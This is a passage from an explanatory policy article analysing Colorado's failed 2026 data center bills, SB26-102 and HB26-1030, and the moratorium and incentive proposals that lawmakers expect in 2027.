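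Denver Water called reporting water use "a positive step" but took no position on SB26-102. Its spokesperson, Todd Hartman, told Cole that the utility approaches statewide policy on local matters "with great caution." That caution makes sense for rules on how a utility manages its supply, but less so for an annual report, which would not restrict the utility's decisions.

Neither bill would have taken much power from local governments. HB26-1030 expressly preserved their control over taxes, land use and permits. SB26-102 preserved their control over land use, except that they could not have made a large data center a use by right. Boulder County could still have adopted its 50 kW limit and Douglas County could still have granted Flexential its rebate, though larger data centers would have had to report such incentives to the state.

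The exception mattered more to places that welcome data centers. Weld County lets staff approve them in its heavier industrial zones without a public hearing, and the bill would probably have required it to add a discretionary review for those above 30 MW. A state minimum limits how permissive a county can be but not how strict, which helps explain why Weld County opposed the bill and Boulder County supported it.

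The fairest division would let the state set terms for electricity costs and public reporting, and let local governments decide location, noise and building size. Water is harder to assign because towns run their own systems but draw on shared rivers. The Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate's *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026) also combines state and local control. It calls for a statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, after which communities would keep the right to refuse them.

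### Whether the bills would have sent data centers to Wyoming

The free-market Independence Institute's *Bad and Worse for Data Centers in Colorado* opposed both bills. It called SB26-102 the "Wyoming Economic Development Plan," arguing that hourly matching would force companies to pay for far more wind, solar and batteries than they needed. It said HB26-1030 would favor large companies such as Amazon and Google, which can afford the paperwork, over smaller competitors.

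The institute overstates SB26-102 when it says the bill required 100 percent hourly matching from 2031. The bill required 100 percent matching over the year as a whole, and the commission would have set the hourly share at whatever it found feasible. But the commission had until June 2030 to decide, so a company signing a 15-year contract in 2027 would not have known one of its largest costs. That alone could have made Wyoming more attractive.

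It is harder to see how HB26-1030 could have driven companies away, since any company that disliked its conditions could have ignored the program and paid the usual tax. The complaint that it favored large companies is stronger, because the $250 million minimum would have excluded many smaller data centers. They would have had to compete against companies that paid no state sales tax on their servers.

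Valdez thought data centers would go to other states if Colorado did nothing. "Wyoming wins, and Texas wins," he said before his bill died. Energy analyst Howard Geller, who supported SB26-102, also told Booth that developers of the largest data centers tend to go where the subsidies are. But lawmakers in at least 28 of the 38 states with sales tax incentives considered rolling them back in 2026, Colorado Newsline reports.

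David Hurlbut, an economist who helped write Texas's market rules, argues in *A Smarter Way to Bring Data Centers to Colorado* (2026) that Texas also attracts data centers by letting them negotiate their own electricity supply. He says this would remain an advantage even if Texas ended its tax breaks, which will cost an estimated $1.3 billion this year. Colorado could therefore match the tax breaks and still lose projects to Texas.

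### What lawmakers plan for 2027

The legislature returns on January 11. Lawmakers expect to consider everything from a moratorium to tax incentives, according to *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (Slevin, 2026). A Focal News article that appears to rework Slevin's describes the main proposals.

Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants one of the first bills he signs to cover data centers and protect against higher electric bills. He is open to tax incentives in places that are losing coal-fired power plants, such as Pueblo and northwestern Colorado, but does not want to force data centers on towns that object. Limiting incentives to those places would cost the state less than HB26-1030 and direct the jobs to communities that need them. But it might attract few companies, since nearly all of Colorado's data centers are on the Front Range.

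Representative Junie Joseph, a Boulder Democrat who voted to postpone HB26-1030, is drafting a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. It would last until the state adopts comprehensive rules on communities, water and energy costs. New York took a similar step in July, stopping construction of large data centers for up to a year while it writes rules, according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

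Joseph's version has no fixed end date, so another deadlock in the legislature would turn it into a ban. Developers faced no new state rules when the 2026 bills failed. Under the moratorium, though, they could not build the largest data centers until the legislature passed something, which would give them a strong reason to compromise. Buildings the size of Flexential's would presumably be unaffected.

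Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown, a Louisville Democrat, are preparing a new version of their bill and have spoken with Weiser's team. They started from the failed compromise but will not say what has changed. In May, Kipp said the next bill would include incentives, but by November she saw little appetite for subsidizing "some of the wealthiest companies in the history of the planet." She still expects a rival bill with tax breaks, although term limits will prevent Valdez from sponsoring it.

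The Colorado Municipal League sees a role for the state but would leave the final decisions to towns. Bev Stables, its lobbyist, said lawmakers could direct state officials to give local governments a framework for regulating data centers. The model codes in SB26-102 would have provided such a framework.

A 120-day session in 2027 would end around May 10, after the current moratoria in Larimer and Jefferson counties expire and 11 days before Denver's does. SB26-102 gave the state about 13 months to write its model codes. On the same schedule, if a bill passes in May 2027, the state would finish the codes in mid-2028, after most of the current moratoria have ended. Unless the legislature moves faster, many towns will have to write their own rules first or extend their moratoria.
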